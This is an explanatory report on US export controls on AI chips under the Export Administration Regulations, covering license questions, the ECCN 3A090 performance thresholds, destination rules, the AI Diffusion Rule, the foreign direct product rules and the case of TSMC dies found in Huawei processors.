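# US export controls on AI chips: the end-use and end-user rules of the Export Administration Regulations

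## How the Export Administration Regulations decide when a license is needed

The United States restricts foreign sales of the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Most of the restrictions are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the federal rules at 15 CFR parts 730 to 774 on exports of commercial goods and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to limit the supply of the most capable chips, and of servers that contain them, to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) justified the limits in the preamble to its second major chip rule, saying that AI models trained on such chips can help design weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional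 weapons and surveillance systems, and that China's government wants those models to surpass the militaries of the United States and its allies.

Commerce gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4801 to 4852). The Act also allows Commerce officials to work abroad, where they check buyers before BIS grants a license and inspect goods after shipment, as BIS notes in *Part 734* of the EAR. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy have the right to review license applications, and disagreements between departments go to an interagency committee. Policy sometimes comes from outside these departments. In the press statement for its latest chip rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

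Most of the chip rules are "interim final rules", which bind companies at once or within weeks, and BIS takes public comments afterwards. Companies complained about this in 2022, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could follow the rules. BIS disagreed, though it simplified the main chip entry. The details can be hard to follow, but the underlying procedure is a fairly short series of questions, and almost every later chip rule changes the answer to one of them.

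### Exports, reexports and transfers

The EAR regulate exports, reexports and transfers (in-country). Exporting means sending an item out of the United States, and reexporting means sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. A transfer (in-country) is a change in an item's end use or end user within a single foreign country. Stops along the way don't change a shipment's destination, so a shipment that passes through Singapore on its way to China is an export to China.

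Under the EAR, a change in an item's end use can count as a transfer even if the item never crosses a border or changes hands. For example, a data center company makes a transfer if it buys servers for its own engineers and later uses them to do work for someone else. That transfer may or may not need a license, but it falls within the EAR, which is how US rules can apply to a chip years after its sale. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the newest data center control covers such changes of use even where the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale.

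Remote use is different, because a customer who logs in to a server from abroad receives no item. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the official position to a January 2009 BIS advisory opinion, which put supplying computing capacity over a network outside the EAR. The November 2026 rule narrows the resulting gap by regulating the hardware based on whom it will serve.

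### The questions in order

Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may go ahead with a transaction without a license unless the EAR requires one. The license requirements are based on ten "general prohibitions", and BIS's guide to them, *Part 732*, has steps numbered as high as 29. For an AI chip, the requirements can be reduced to seven questions.

An exporter has to ask whether an item is subject to the EAR. Everything in the United States is, including goods passing through, and so is every item of US origin anywhere in the world. A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than 25 percent of its value for most destinations, or 10 percent for the most heavily sanctioned. For some kinds of item, any amount is enough. Under the foreign direct product rules, a foreign-made item can also be subject to the EAR because US technology, software or equipment was used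 to make it. These rules are how the EAR apply to a chip fabricated in Taiwan. Published information and software mostly fall outside the EAR, as do weapons that the State Department regulates. An item does not need a license merely because it is subject to the EAR; whether it needs one depends on the questions that follow.

Whether an item needs a license depends partly on its classification. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips above certain performance thresholds fall mainly under ECCN 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99. Exporters may classify their own goods or ask BIS for a ruling. An exporter who misclassifies an item still needs whatever license the correct classification requires.

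Where is it going? For most goods the exporter takes the "reason for control" in the ECCN entry, such as national security or missile technology, and looks up the destination on a Country Chart, where an X means that a license is required. For AI chips the main reason is "regional stability", and BIS sets out the destinations in section 742.6 of the EAR, mostly by reference to its country groups. These are lettered lists, and a country can be on several:

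| Country group | What puts a country in it |
|---|---|
| A:5 and A:6 | Close partners of the United States, which get easier terms |
| D:1 | National security concerns |
| D:4 | Missile technology concerns |
| D:5 | A US arms embargo; China is here |
| E:1 and E:2 | Support for terrorism (E:1) or a unilateral US embargo (E:2) |

References to China in the EAR include Hong Kong but not Macau, so the chip rules add Macau by name.

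Whether a license is needed depends partly on who will receive the item. The exporter has to consider everyone in the transaction, including middlemen, not only the company that pays. Some people are under denial orders, which bar them from all US exports, and BIS rarely authorizes anything for them. Others are on the Entity List, which names foreign parties. According to BIS's licensing guidance, exporters in most instances need a license to send a listed party any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary. For AI chips, the requirement also depends on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

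Certain uses require a license whatever country the item is going to. Weapons of mass destruction are the oldest example, and BIS has added supercomputers, chip factories and now some data centers. US citizens and companies also may not support weapons programs or certain foreign military-intelligence bodies, even when the goods involved are wholly foreign.

A license exception is a standing permission to ship without an individual license, on stated conditions. Exceptions are generally available when the license requirement comes from an item's classification and destination. They are much scarcer when it comes from a prohibited use or user, and none exists for a denial order. Separate restrictions in section 740.2 can also rule out all exceptions at once. If several exceptions are available, the exporter may use the broadest.

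The seventh question, how BIS will review an application, arises only if the exporter needs a license and no exception applies. The EAR set a standard of review for each type of case, which may be a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval, or case-by-case review with no presumption either way. The standard can matter more than the license requirement itself. In its 2023 rule, BIS required licenses for chips going to a wide range of countries, but presumed approval for most destinations outside Country Group D:5 and Macau, unless the buyer had its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Two companies could therefore face the same license requirement but have very different chances of getting the chips. License conditions still bind the holder after shipment, and breaking one is itself a violation.

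An exporter who concludes that a shipment from the United States needs no license enters the code for "no license required" in the electronic filing, and by doing so certifies that this is true.

### Controls on the item and controls on its use

The license requirements come in two families, and they work differently enough that it pays to keep them apart.

Part 742 of the EAR bases license requirements on what an item is and where it is going. These requirements cover only items on the Commerce Control List, and they apply regardless of what the exporter believes about the customer. A company that ships a 3A090 chip to Shanghai without a license or an exception has broken the rules even if the buyer is a hospital.

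Part 744 contains license requirements based on end use and end user. Unless a particular section provides otherwise, they apply to everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, which normally need no license. They can also require a license for a country to which the item could otherwise be exported without one. But they usually depend on what the exporter knows. General Prohibition Five, which puts part 744 into effect, forbids a person to "knowingly" supply a prohibited use or user. A seller who knew the purpose of a shipment can therefore be in violation even if a seller who had no way of knowing it would not be.

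The chip rules do not divide cleanly between destination controls in part 742 and end-use and end-user controls in part 744. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) puts the new requirement for Malaysia in part 742 but exempts buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, so a destination control depends partly on who is buying. The same rule puts its data center control in part 744, but that control covers only advanced chips and related items, not everything subject to the EAR.

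### Knowledge and General Prohibition Ten

Under the EAR, knowledge includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will come about. Such awareness can be inferred from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them, under the definition BIS set out in a 2004 notice that proposed to revise it. According to NYU's compliance blog, the high-probability test has been in the EAR since 1996 and in the US law against foreign bribery since 1988, where it serves to catch companies that pay bribes through agents and avoid asking about them.

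BIS calls the warning signs "red flags". One example is an order for equipment configured for 120 volts from a customer in a country that uses 220, which suggests that the equipment is going somewhere else. A seller that sees a red flag must inquire. Without a red flag, it may rely on what the customer says and need not verify it unless another part of the EAR expressly requires it to. But a seller may not keep itself ignorant by telling its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing the product's end use, end user or destination.

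This standard works well against sellers who deliberately ignore warning signs, but less well against a customer who lies competently, because a well-prepared front company may show no signs that an ordinary seller would notice. Any control that depends on use has this limit. BIS has responded by adding more specific checks to the chip rules instead of relying on the general definition.

General Prohibition Ten applies to more than the exporter. Nobody may sell, buy, finance, transport, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR with knowledge that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. No license exception is available. Suppose a cloud company buys servers in good faith in January and learns in March that a reseller had smuggled them. From March on, the company may not simply keep running them. A technician who knows about the smuggling may not repair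 them, and a bank that knows may not lend against them. In practice, the prohibition has an effect only if someone discovers the violation.

### One server sold to a firm in Malaysia

Take a company in California that sells a server with restricted AI chips to a hosting firm in Kuala Lumpur.

The server is in the United States, so it is subject to the EAR. If the seller shipped it from a factory in Taiwan instead, the seller would have to apply the foreign direct product rules and the tests for US content to determine whether the EAR covered it. The server is classified under 4A090 if the chips inside exceed the thresholds, and otherwise under another entry with looser terms.

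Destination used to be the easier part of this order to assess, because Malaysia is in none of the D groups that the chip rules use. BIS declined to enforce the one earlier rule that would have required a license worldwide, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Since 19 November 2026, a license requirement has applied directly to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there run an unacceptable risk of diversion to other users. Sellers who use the exclusion for US-headquartered buyers have reporting duties.

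So the seller needs to know who owns the hosting firm. The Malaysia requirement might not apply if the parent is a US company. If the parent is Chinese, a different requirement applies, which covers companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau wherever they operate. If the hosting firm or a company that owns it is on the Entity List, the seller also has to work out how far the listing extends to subsidiaries.

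Use is harder to establish because a hosting firm lets other people use its machines. If its customers include a Chinese AI developer, the new data center control may apply. That control's threshold for computing power covers the whole data center, or several linked ones, so even the seller of a single server has reason to ask what other hardware is installed. A military customer or a supercomputer project would raise questions under other provisions of part 744. If a license is necessary and no exception fits, the standard of review will depend on which requirement applies to the order and on who owns or controls the buyer.

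The same licensing questions arise again if the server is sold, moved or put to a new use after delivery. If the hosting firm sells it to another company in Kuala Lumpur, that is a transfer, and if it trucks the server to Singapore, that is a reexport. Keeping the server but taking on a new tenant can amount to a change of end use. In each case, the Malaysian firm is now in the exporter's position, and the California company may not know that anything has happened. If the server ends up in China without a license, General Prohibition Ten applies to everyone who knows this and still deals in the server.

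### The main chip rules by date

Since 2022, BIS has repeatedly changed the answers to the same questions. The law firm Cleary traces the rules up to early 2025. Following Executive Order 14434, official texts from late 2026 onward use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

- 7 October 2022: BIS creates classifications for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and adds controls on supercomputer and chip-making uses in China.
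- 17 October 2023: BIS redraws the chip thresholds, adds more countries, and extends the controls to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau.
- 5 December 2024: BIS publishes *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and on foreign-made chip-making equipment.
- 15 and 16 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing, and then *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), for chip foundries and packaging firms.
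- 15 January 2026: BIS publishes *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moves certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- 19 November 2026: BIS adds the control on data centers that serve companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau, requires licenses for five more countries, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

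## Which AI chips are controlled and which destinations need a license

Whether a processor falls under ECCN 3A090 depends mainly on two numbers, its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density. An exporter can get both from the chip's specifications, without testing the chip or knowing what software the buyer will run.

### How BIS scores a chip

TPP is a measure of peak speed at the arithmetic behind AI models, most of which consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. The technical notes to 3A090 give the formula:

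TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation, where MacTOPS is the theoretical number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 matches the convention on data sheets, which count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. An exporter can therefore multiply the advertised speed by the bit length without doubling it. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800.

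The formula includes bit length because chips do short calculations faster than long ones. The H100 does about half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones, which gives almost exactly the same TPP. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. The headline 8-bit figure on Nvidia's H100 data sheet, 3,958 trillion operations per second, assumes the chip can skip half of the values in a calculation because they are zero, a feature called sparsity. Exporters have to use the lower figure for calculations without sparsity.

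Performance density relates the same score to the size of the chip:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

Only silicon with non-planar transistors counts toward the die area used to calculate performance density, which in practice means silicon made with processes of about 16 nanometers or finer. A designer therefore can't lower a chip's performance density by attaching silicon made with an older, cheaper process.

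ECCN 3A090 has two tiers for processors, and a chip can enter each tier in two ways:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to just under 4,800 | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are outside both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800. This excludes most gaming cards, but not the fastest ones, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300 and falls under 3A090.a.

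Nvidia's and AMD's published specifications give these results for some well-known data center chips:

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H100, H200 and H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3A090.a |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | Neither tier |
| Nvidia B200 | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | about 20,900 | 3A090.a |

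Most of these chips are nowhere near the line. (For applications to ship to China, BIS drew a separate line in January 2026 at a TPP of 21,000, and the H200 and the MI325X are both below it.)

The H20 falls just outside 3A090.b. Its TPP is 32 points below 2,400, and a chip with that TPP falls under 3A090.b only if its performance density is at least 3.2. The H20's density is about 2.9, based on a die area of about 814 square millimeters, similar to the H100's. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS published these thresholds.

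TPP also leaves out memory speed. When a trained model answers users, the chip often spends more time fetching data than calculating, and the H20's memory is faster than the original H100's. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to send the H20 to China despite the chip's TPP, and that the same applied to any other chip that matched its memory or connection speeds.

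### Why BIS dropped the 2022 test

The two-tier thresholds date from October 2023. BIS's first chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), placed a chip under 3A090 only if it both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The second condition covered connection speed because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow connections hold up the whole cluster. But manufacturers can easily change a chip's connection speed. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers two substitutes that did not meet the 2022 test. The A800 calculated as fast as the A100 but connected at 400, and the H800 was a version of the H100 that connected at 400 instead of 900.

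The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s despite their slower connections, though it needed considerable engineering to keep the chips busy while data moved between them.

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the connection test, which brought the A800 and H800 under 3A090.a on TPP alone. Performance density addresses a different workaround, replacing one large restricted chip with several small ones. A chip built like the A100 but a third of the size would have a TPP of about 1,660, well under 4,800, but its density would be the same as the A100's, about 6.0, so it would still be in 3A090.a.

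### Memory, servers and the ".z" entries

BIS added a third paragraph, 3A090.c, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). It covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The threshold is a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, which every such stack in production at the time exceeded. Memory already packaged with a processor is outside 3A090.c, because the finished product is classified as a processor. The control is aimed at Chinese chip designers, who can use imported memory to complete their own processors, and it applies to fewer destinations than the processor tiers. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the December 2024 package as concentrating on China, Macau and the other D:5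 countries.

ECCN 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain controlled chips. Items with upper-tier chips fall under 4A090.a, and those with lower-tier chips fall under 4A090.b. One qualifying chip is enough for an item to be covered, so a seller can't average the performance of a server's parts.

Some products that meet the 3A090 or 4A090 thresholds are classified under a different ECCN because of another feature, most often encryption. BIS therefore added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other ECCNs to cover these products. A server with ordinary encryption features, for example, might fall under 5A992.z instead of 4A090, and it needs a license for the same destinations. Without the ".z" paragraphs, an exporter could avoid the chip controls by classifying an AI server as an encryption product.

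### The destinations

The destination rule for 3A090 processors and the computers that contain them is in section 742.6(a)(6)(iii) of the EAR. The rule has had two parts since 19 November 2026.

An exporter needs a license to export controlled AI chips to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. This requirement dates from October 2023, and Morrison Foerster describes the November 2026 rule as restoring it. It extends well beyond China, since D:4, the missile technology group, brought in Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The 2023 version excludes countries that are also in A:5 or A:6, the partner groups, such as Israel, which is in both D:4 and A:6.

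An exporter also needs a license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. None is in Country Group D, and Singapore is in Country Group A:6. BIS put this requirement in the paragraph that used to contain the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement for upper-tier chips, which suggests that BIS is mainly concerned with those chips. Goods already in transit had a conditional 30-day grace period.

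The five-country requirement doesn't apply if the company receiving or using the chips, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company therefore doesn't need a license under this provision to equip its data center in Malaysia. A Malaysian company does, and so does a Japanese one, even though Japan is among the closest US partners.

Exporters, reexporters and transferors that use the exclusion must report the transactions to BIS. According to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter, section 743.10 of the EAR requires these reports monthly, with the first cycle on 1 December 2026. The exclusion lifts only the destination requirement, so the data center control (with its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP) and the parent-company requirement can still apply.

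The Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and lists possible responses: import restrictions, new license requirements, a lower standing in the export control system, and action against the companies involved.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

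The five-country requirement is stricter than the rules companies had been operating under in practice, but much looser than the text of the EAR the day before, which still contained a worldwide license requirement.

That requirement comes from *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which BIS published on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Exporters would have needed a license to send upper-tier chips anywhere. How easily they could get one, or avoid needing one, would have depended on which of three tiers the destination and the buyer's headquarters were in. The terms below follow the text of *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

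| Tier | Members | Terms for upper-tier chips |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Germany | A license exception for companies with headquarters in the tier; otherwise a presumption of approval |
| Middle | Every country not in another tier | A presumption of approval up to a national quota, then denial |
| Restricted | D:5 countries and Macau | A presumption of denial |

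The quota for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave the US government security assurances could get up to twice that. Small buyers could use License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP), which allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Large operators could apply to become "validated end users", approved in advance to build data centers in one country or in many. They had to meet security conditions and limits on how they distributed their computing power worldwide.

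The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed AI models under a new entry, ECCN 4E091. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and a closed model is one whose developer has not published them. The entry covered closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, but exempted those trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold could rise as open models improved. Exporting covered weights to any destination required a license, with a presumption of denial for users whose headquarters or ultimate parent were outside the partner tier. A companion foreign direct product rule applied the same control to models trained abroad on US-controlled chips.

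Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The worldwide license requirement stayed in the EAR until BIS replaced the rule a year and a half later.

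The Diffusion Rule had rewritten older provisions on the assumption that the worldwide requirement would be in force. For example, BIS had cut the separate requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China back to lower-tier processors and memory, because the worldwide requirement already covered upper-tier processors. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a literal reader could argue that a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia could buy the best chips without a license but needed one for weaker chips. BIS evidently did not read its rules that way. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency confirmed that the requirement for such companies applied worldwide. But companies had to rely on the agency's statements to know which parts of the regulation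 applied.

The November 2026 rule formally removed the worldwide requirement, the quotas, the data center program for validated end users, and the exceptions for partner countries and small buyers. It also removed ECCN 4E091 and its foreign direct product rule, so no entry on the Commerce Control List is now specific to model weights. The general end-use and end-user rules in part 744 still apply to unpublished weights that are subject to the EAR, so a developer can't knowingly supply them to a weapons program.

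BIS kept two parts: License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), for companies that make or store chips and servers, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without that scope, the new requirements for Brazil or Malaysia might not have covered chips shipped there directly from a factory in Taiwan.

### The license exceptions that survive

For the D-group countries, and for companies with a D:5 or Macau parent, section 740.2 of the EAR rules out every license exception except those it names. With the partner-country exception deleted, the main ones are:

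| Exception | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) | Less capable data center chips, and chips not meant for data centers, to Macau, D:5 countries and companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent there, after notice to BIS |
| Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) | The same kinds of chip to other destinations, and transfers within Macau or a D:5 country |
| Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) | Items for private companies to develop, produce or store, if the final customers are outside Macau and D:5 |
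| High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) | Some memory, on conditions that let the seller account for it after packaging |

A few older exceptions also remain in part, for certain temporary shipments, replacement parts, US government use, and basic operating software and updates.

License exceptions NAC and ACA are not available for a chip that is in 3A090.a and that its maker designed or marketed for data centers. This excludes the H200 and B200. An RTX 4090 may qualify because it is a gaming card, and so may a data center chip in 3A090.b. NAC requires the seller to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping, and BIS can respond by requiring a license. ACA, which BIS split off from NAC in April 2024, has no notice period. According to EMSNow's *Correcting and Clarifying Export Controls Issued on Advanced Computing*, ACA originally covered destinations in country groups D:1 and D:4, except Macau and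 those also in D:5.

ACM probably matters most for the five new countries, because Malaysia and Thailand have large electronics industries. A private company there can receive restricted chips to build into servers for customers in, for example, Europe, as long as neither it nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. It has to keep a count of controlled items entering and leaving each facility and update the count at least every six months. ACM does not cover ordinary use, so a manufacturer in Thailand that wants to install the same servers in its own data center needs another basis.

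### The dispute over the five countries

BIS says it chose the five countries because of the risk of diversion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence for this. Being a trading hub or having many data centers doesn't show that a country tolerates smuggling. Smuggling chips into China was already illegal before November 2026, and the article also asks how much of the problem new licenses can solve and how much calls for better enforcement of existing requirements.

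The public case is strongest for Malaysia. In an October 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, called the country "a high-risk transshipment point for illegal chip diversion". But he also credited Malaysian officials with starting to crack down, and he proposed cooperative remedies: help with screening the owners of new data centers, and technical measures to track chips. This evidence doesn't apply to Brazil, which has had far less public attention as a smuggling route. BIS may have intelligence that it can't publish, but outsiders can't tell whether the five are the worst risks or why other transit countries are missing from the list.

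Gayed welcomes the exclusion for American companies and describes the result as a rulebook that favors US cloud companies over foreign competitors in five fast-growing markets. BIS could defend the distinction on security grounds, since US courts and regulators can reach an American parent far more easily than an independent hosting firm in Jakarta. But nationality is a rough proxy for risk, because the rules require a license for an honest Indonesian company and only a report about a careless American one.

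The cost to the countries concerned could be large. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) warned that closer scrutiny could slow the industry. Malaysia's government told operators to comply, but two weeks later its minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules because they lacked proper records of who in the country was buying the chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). This lends some support to BIS, because a government that doesn't know who has the chips will struggle to notice when they leave. License applications and the monthly reports should give the US government many of the missing names for new shipments, but Malaysia will have them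 only if the US shares them.

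## How US rules reach chips made in foreign factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's AI chips, including Nvidia's and AMD's. A chip can go from TSMC's factory to a packaging plant elsewhere in Taiwan and then to a server maker in Thailand without ever entering the United States. The EAR may still cover it because it contains US parts or because US technology and machines were used to make it. The second reason matters far more for chips.

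### The de minimis rule

The test for US parts is the de minimis rule, in section 734.4 of the EAR. A company adds up the value of the US-origin components and bundled software in a foreign-made product, counting only those that would need a license if it shipped them on their own to the same destination. It then divides by the value of the product:

controlled US content (%) = 100 × value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the foreign-made product

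Suppose a company in Taiwan assembles a $200,000 server that contains $40,000 of US parts, all of which would need a license to be shipped to either China or Iran. The controlled content is 20 percent of the server's value, so under this test the EAR cover the server if it goes to Iran, where the limit is 10 percent, but not if it goes to China, where the limit is 25 percent.

A processor leaving TSMC's factory has almost no US content under the de minimis rule. The most valuable American contribution is usually the design, but a design is technology used to make the chip, and the formula for physical goods counts only what is built into them. The rule therefore matters mostly for servers and other equipment. Even when their US content is low, these products can still be subject to the EAR under a foreign direct product rule. For a few products, including some machines that print advanced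 chips, any controlled US content can be enough to make them subject to the EAR. Sellers also can't rely on the de minimis percentages under the new data center control.

### The foreign direct product rules

A foreign direct product rule has two parts, and an item must meet both.

The product part covers the "direct product" of specified US technology or software. It also covers anything made in a factory if the factory, or a major piece of equipment in it, is itself such a direct product. Equipment made outside the United States can qualify, such as a machine built in Singapore to an American company's design. Chip designers depend on software from the US companies Synopsys and Cadence, and advanced chip factories use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. In its January 2025 rule for foundries, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was "extremely challenging" to exceed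 the original chip thresholds without US technology, software and tools.

The other part is about where the item is going, what it is for, or who will get it. Three versions matter most for AI chips:

| Version | Foreign-made items covered | Destination, use or user |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing, § 734.9(h) | Chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090, their ".z" equivalents and related technology | Anywhere in the world |
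| Supercomputer, § 734.9(i) | Any item made with the specified US technology or equipment | A supercomputer in a D:5 country or Macau, or parts for one |
| Entity List, § 734.9(e) | Varies with the footnote beside the company's name; for Huawei, any item made with the specified US technology or equipment | A company with one of these footnotes that is a party to the deal, or whose products will use the item |

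The supercomputer and Entity List versions depend on knowledge, which the EAR defines broadly. They cover far more kinds of chip than the advanced computing version because they have no performance threshold. BIS created the first Entity List version in 2020 for the Chinese technology company Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, even with phone processors. In October 2023, BIS applied another Entity List version to two Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 companies in all. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* notes that foundries then needed a license to send these companies the chips they had ordered.

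BIS added two more rules of this type in December 2024, according to Faegre Drinker (2024). They target chipmaking machines. The official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A month later, BIS gave itself the power to tell a company directly that particular foreign-made goods met one of these rules and needed a license.

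In October 2022, the destination part of the advanced computing version covered chips going to China. BIS extended it to the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries in 2023, and the AI Diffusion Rule made it worldwide in January 2025. Morrison Foerster points out that the November 2026 rule left it worldwide.

A controlled chip shipped from Taiwan to Germany is therefore subject to the EAR, though it normally needs no license. If the German buyer later resells the chip to a company in Malaysia, or starts using it for a Chinese AI developer, the buyer has to check the US rules again. If BIS had gone back to the 2023 scope, a chip made in Taiwan for a German customer might have stayed outside the EAR until somebody planned to send it to a D-group country.

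### TSMC dies in Huawei processors

These rules depend on the foundry knowing what it is making and for whom. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die (the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019. According to Reuters, TSMC had already stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after finding that a chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in Huawei's processor. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

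Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials put the quantity at more than 2 million dies. Lennart Heim, then at the research organization RAND, told Reuters the following month that it was nearly 3 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated 2.9 million, which is probably the best figure available. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for about 1.4 million processors before any losses in packaging.

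TSMC may not have known about Huawei, but the license requirement didn't depend on its knowing. Sophgo is a Chinese company, and a 3A090 chip needs a license for China whoever the customer is. The harder question for a foundry is whether the chip it has been asked to make is a 3A090 chip. Heim argued that, given this chip's design, TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a US penalty of $1 billion or more.

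BIS responded in November 2024 by sending TSMC a letter that restricted shipments of certain advanced chips to Chinese customers, Reuters reported. In January 2025, it added 16 entities, including Sophgo, to the Entity List and issued a general rule for foundries.

### The presumption against advanced chips

In the preamble to the January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security describes much the same problem, in which a customer misstates what its chip can do and the foundry has no good way to check. The chip's performance is hard to work out from a design file, and the foundry's contract may forbid it to analyze the file. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product.

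In 2023, BIS tried to help foundries with a red flag for products that had more than 50 billion transistors and contained high-bandwidth memory. It later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the 3A090 thresholds, and that the red flag gave foundries no guidance on those chips.

Since 2025, foundries and packagers have had to presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a if it is made with a "16/14 nanometer" or finer process, or has non-planar transistors. They must also presume that its designer intended it for data centers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that 3A090.a excludes some chips not meant for data centers, so without this second presumption a customer could avoid the rule by calling its AI chip a graphics or phone chip.

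A foundry or packager can overcome the presumption in these ways:

| Route | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Approved designer | US agencies have vetted the designer and BIS has listed it. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Broadcom |
| Authorized designer | The designer has its headquarters in Taiwan or an A:1 or A:5 country, is not located in a D:5 country or Macau and has no ultimate parent there, and gives the foundry information for quarterly reports to BIS |
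| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry packages the chip outside D:5 countries and Macau, and attests that the transistor count is below the limit |
| Approved packager | One of the packagers on BIS's list, originally 24, attests to the same thing |

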